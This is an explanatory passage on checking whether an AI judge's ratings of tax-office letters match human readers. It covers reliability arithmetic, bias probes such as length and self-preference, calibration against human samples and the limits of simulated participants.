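Suppose a tax office wants a model to rate its future letters. It first needs ratings from the kind of people who will receive them, and it has to make sure that participants haven't used a model to answer. A reasonable start is 100 letters with 20 ratings each, which 500 people could provide by rating four letters each. If agreement between individuals is 0.1, the reliability of an average of 20 ratings is:

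20 × 0.1 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 0.69

The office then randomly splits each letter's raters into two groups of ten and compares the groups with each other and with the model. This avoids an unfair comparison that *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about. A majority vote is less noisy than one person's rating, so a model may agree with the majority more closely than two people agree with each other, even if the model is no better than either person.

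These are invented results for four of the letters:

| Letter | Group 1 | Group 2 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| B | 4.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| C | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| D | 5.3 | 4.9 | 6.3 |

The two groups differ by 0.35 points on average. The model's scores are all higher than group 2's, by an average of 0.95. Subtracting 0.95 from each of the model's scores reduces the average error to 0.30. The model also ranks the letters in the same order as group 1. It can therefore compare these letters about as well as ten people can, but without the correction, it would wrongly score letter B above 5. The office should estimate the correction on some letters and test it on others, and do the same with any changes to the model's prompt.

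Next, the office can alter some letters to look for specific biases:

| Change to the letter | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Add 60 words but no new facts | The model rewards length more than readers do |
| Have the judging model reword it without changing the facts | The model favours its own style |
| Replace the true reason with a false one | The model catches errors that readers miss, or misses errors that they catch |
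| Make a change that readers don't care about | The model reports a difference where readers see none |

People should also rate both versions in each case. If padding a letter raises the model's score by 0.5 and people's ratings by 0.4, the model is biased by only 0.1 as a substitute for people.

Simulated participants often react to things that real ones ignore. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

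The office should repeat the validation whenever it changes the judge (including its settings), the model that writes the letters, or the audience. When Wardatzky and colleagues slightly increased the randomness of one judge's output, its average rating rose by 0.42 points. Because audiences can differ, Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately on each group. In Feustel and colleagues' study, for example, experts and laypeople differed on accuracy.

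### Combining model and human ratings

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes three options after such a check: trust the simulated answers, correct them, or do without them. If a judge ranks letters well but exaggerates the differences between them, its answers might be worth correcting.

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration when researchers want to draw firm conclusions. Suppose a judge scores 400 letters and rates model A's letters 0.60 points higher than model B's. People rate a random 100 of these letters. On those 100, the judge's scores favor model A by 0.55 points and people's ratings favor it by 0.35, so the judge overstates the difference by 0.20. The corrected estimate for all 400 letters is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

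The correction removes the judge's average bias, but how much money it saves depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with people's. If the correlation is r, the office can reduce the number of human ratings it needs by at most a fraction r², even with unlimited simulated ratings and the best weighting. GPT-4o's scores have a correlation of 0.251 with individual fidelity ratings, so the office could use at most about 6% fewer human ratings.

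A tax office can accept more risk with early drafts of its letters. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), which simulates people's answers to a workload questionnaire, proposes using these simulations to refine designs before testing them on people. The office could similarly have a model score 30 versions of a letter, then show people the five highest-scoring versions and a few low-scoring ones in case the model misjudged them. The survey would still need to test whether people understand the letters, because even perfectly predicted ratings don't measure understanding.
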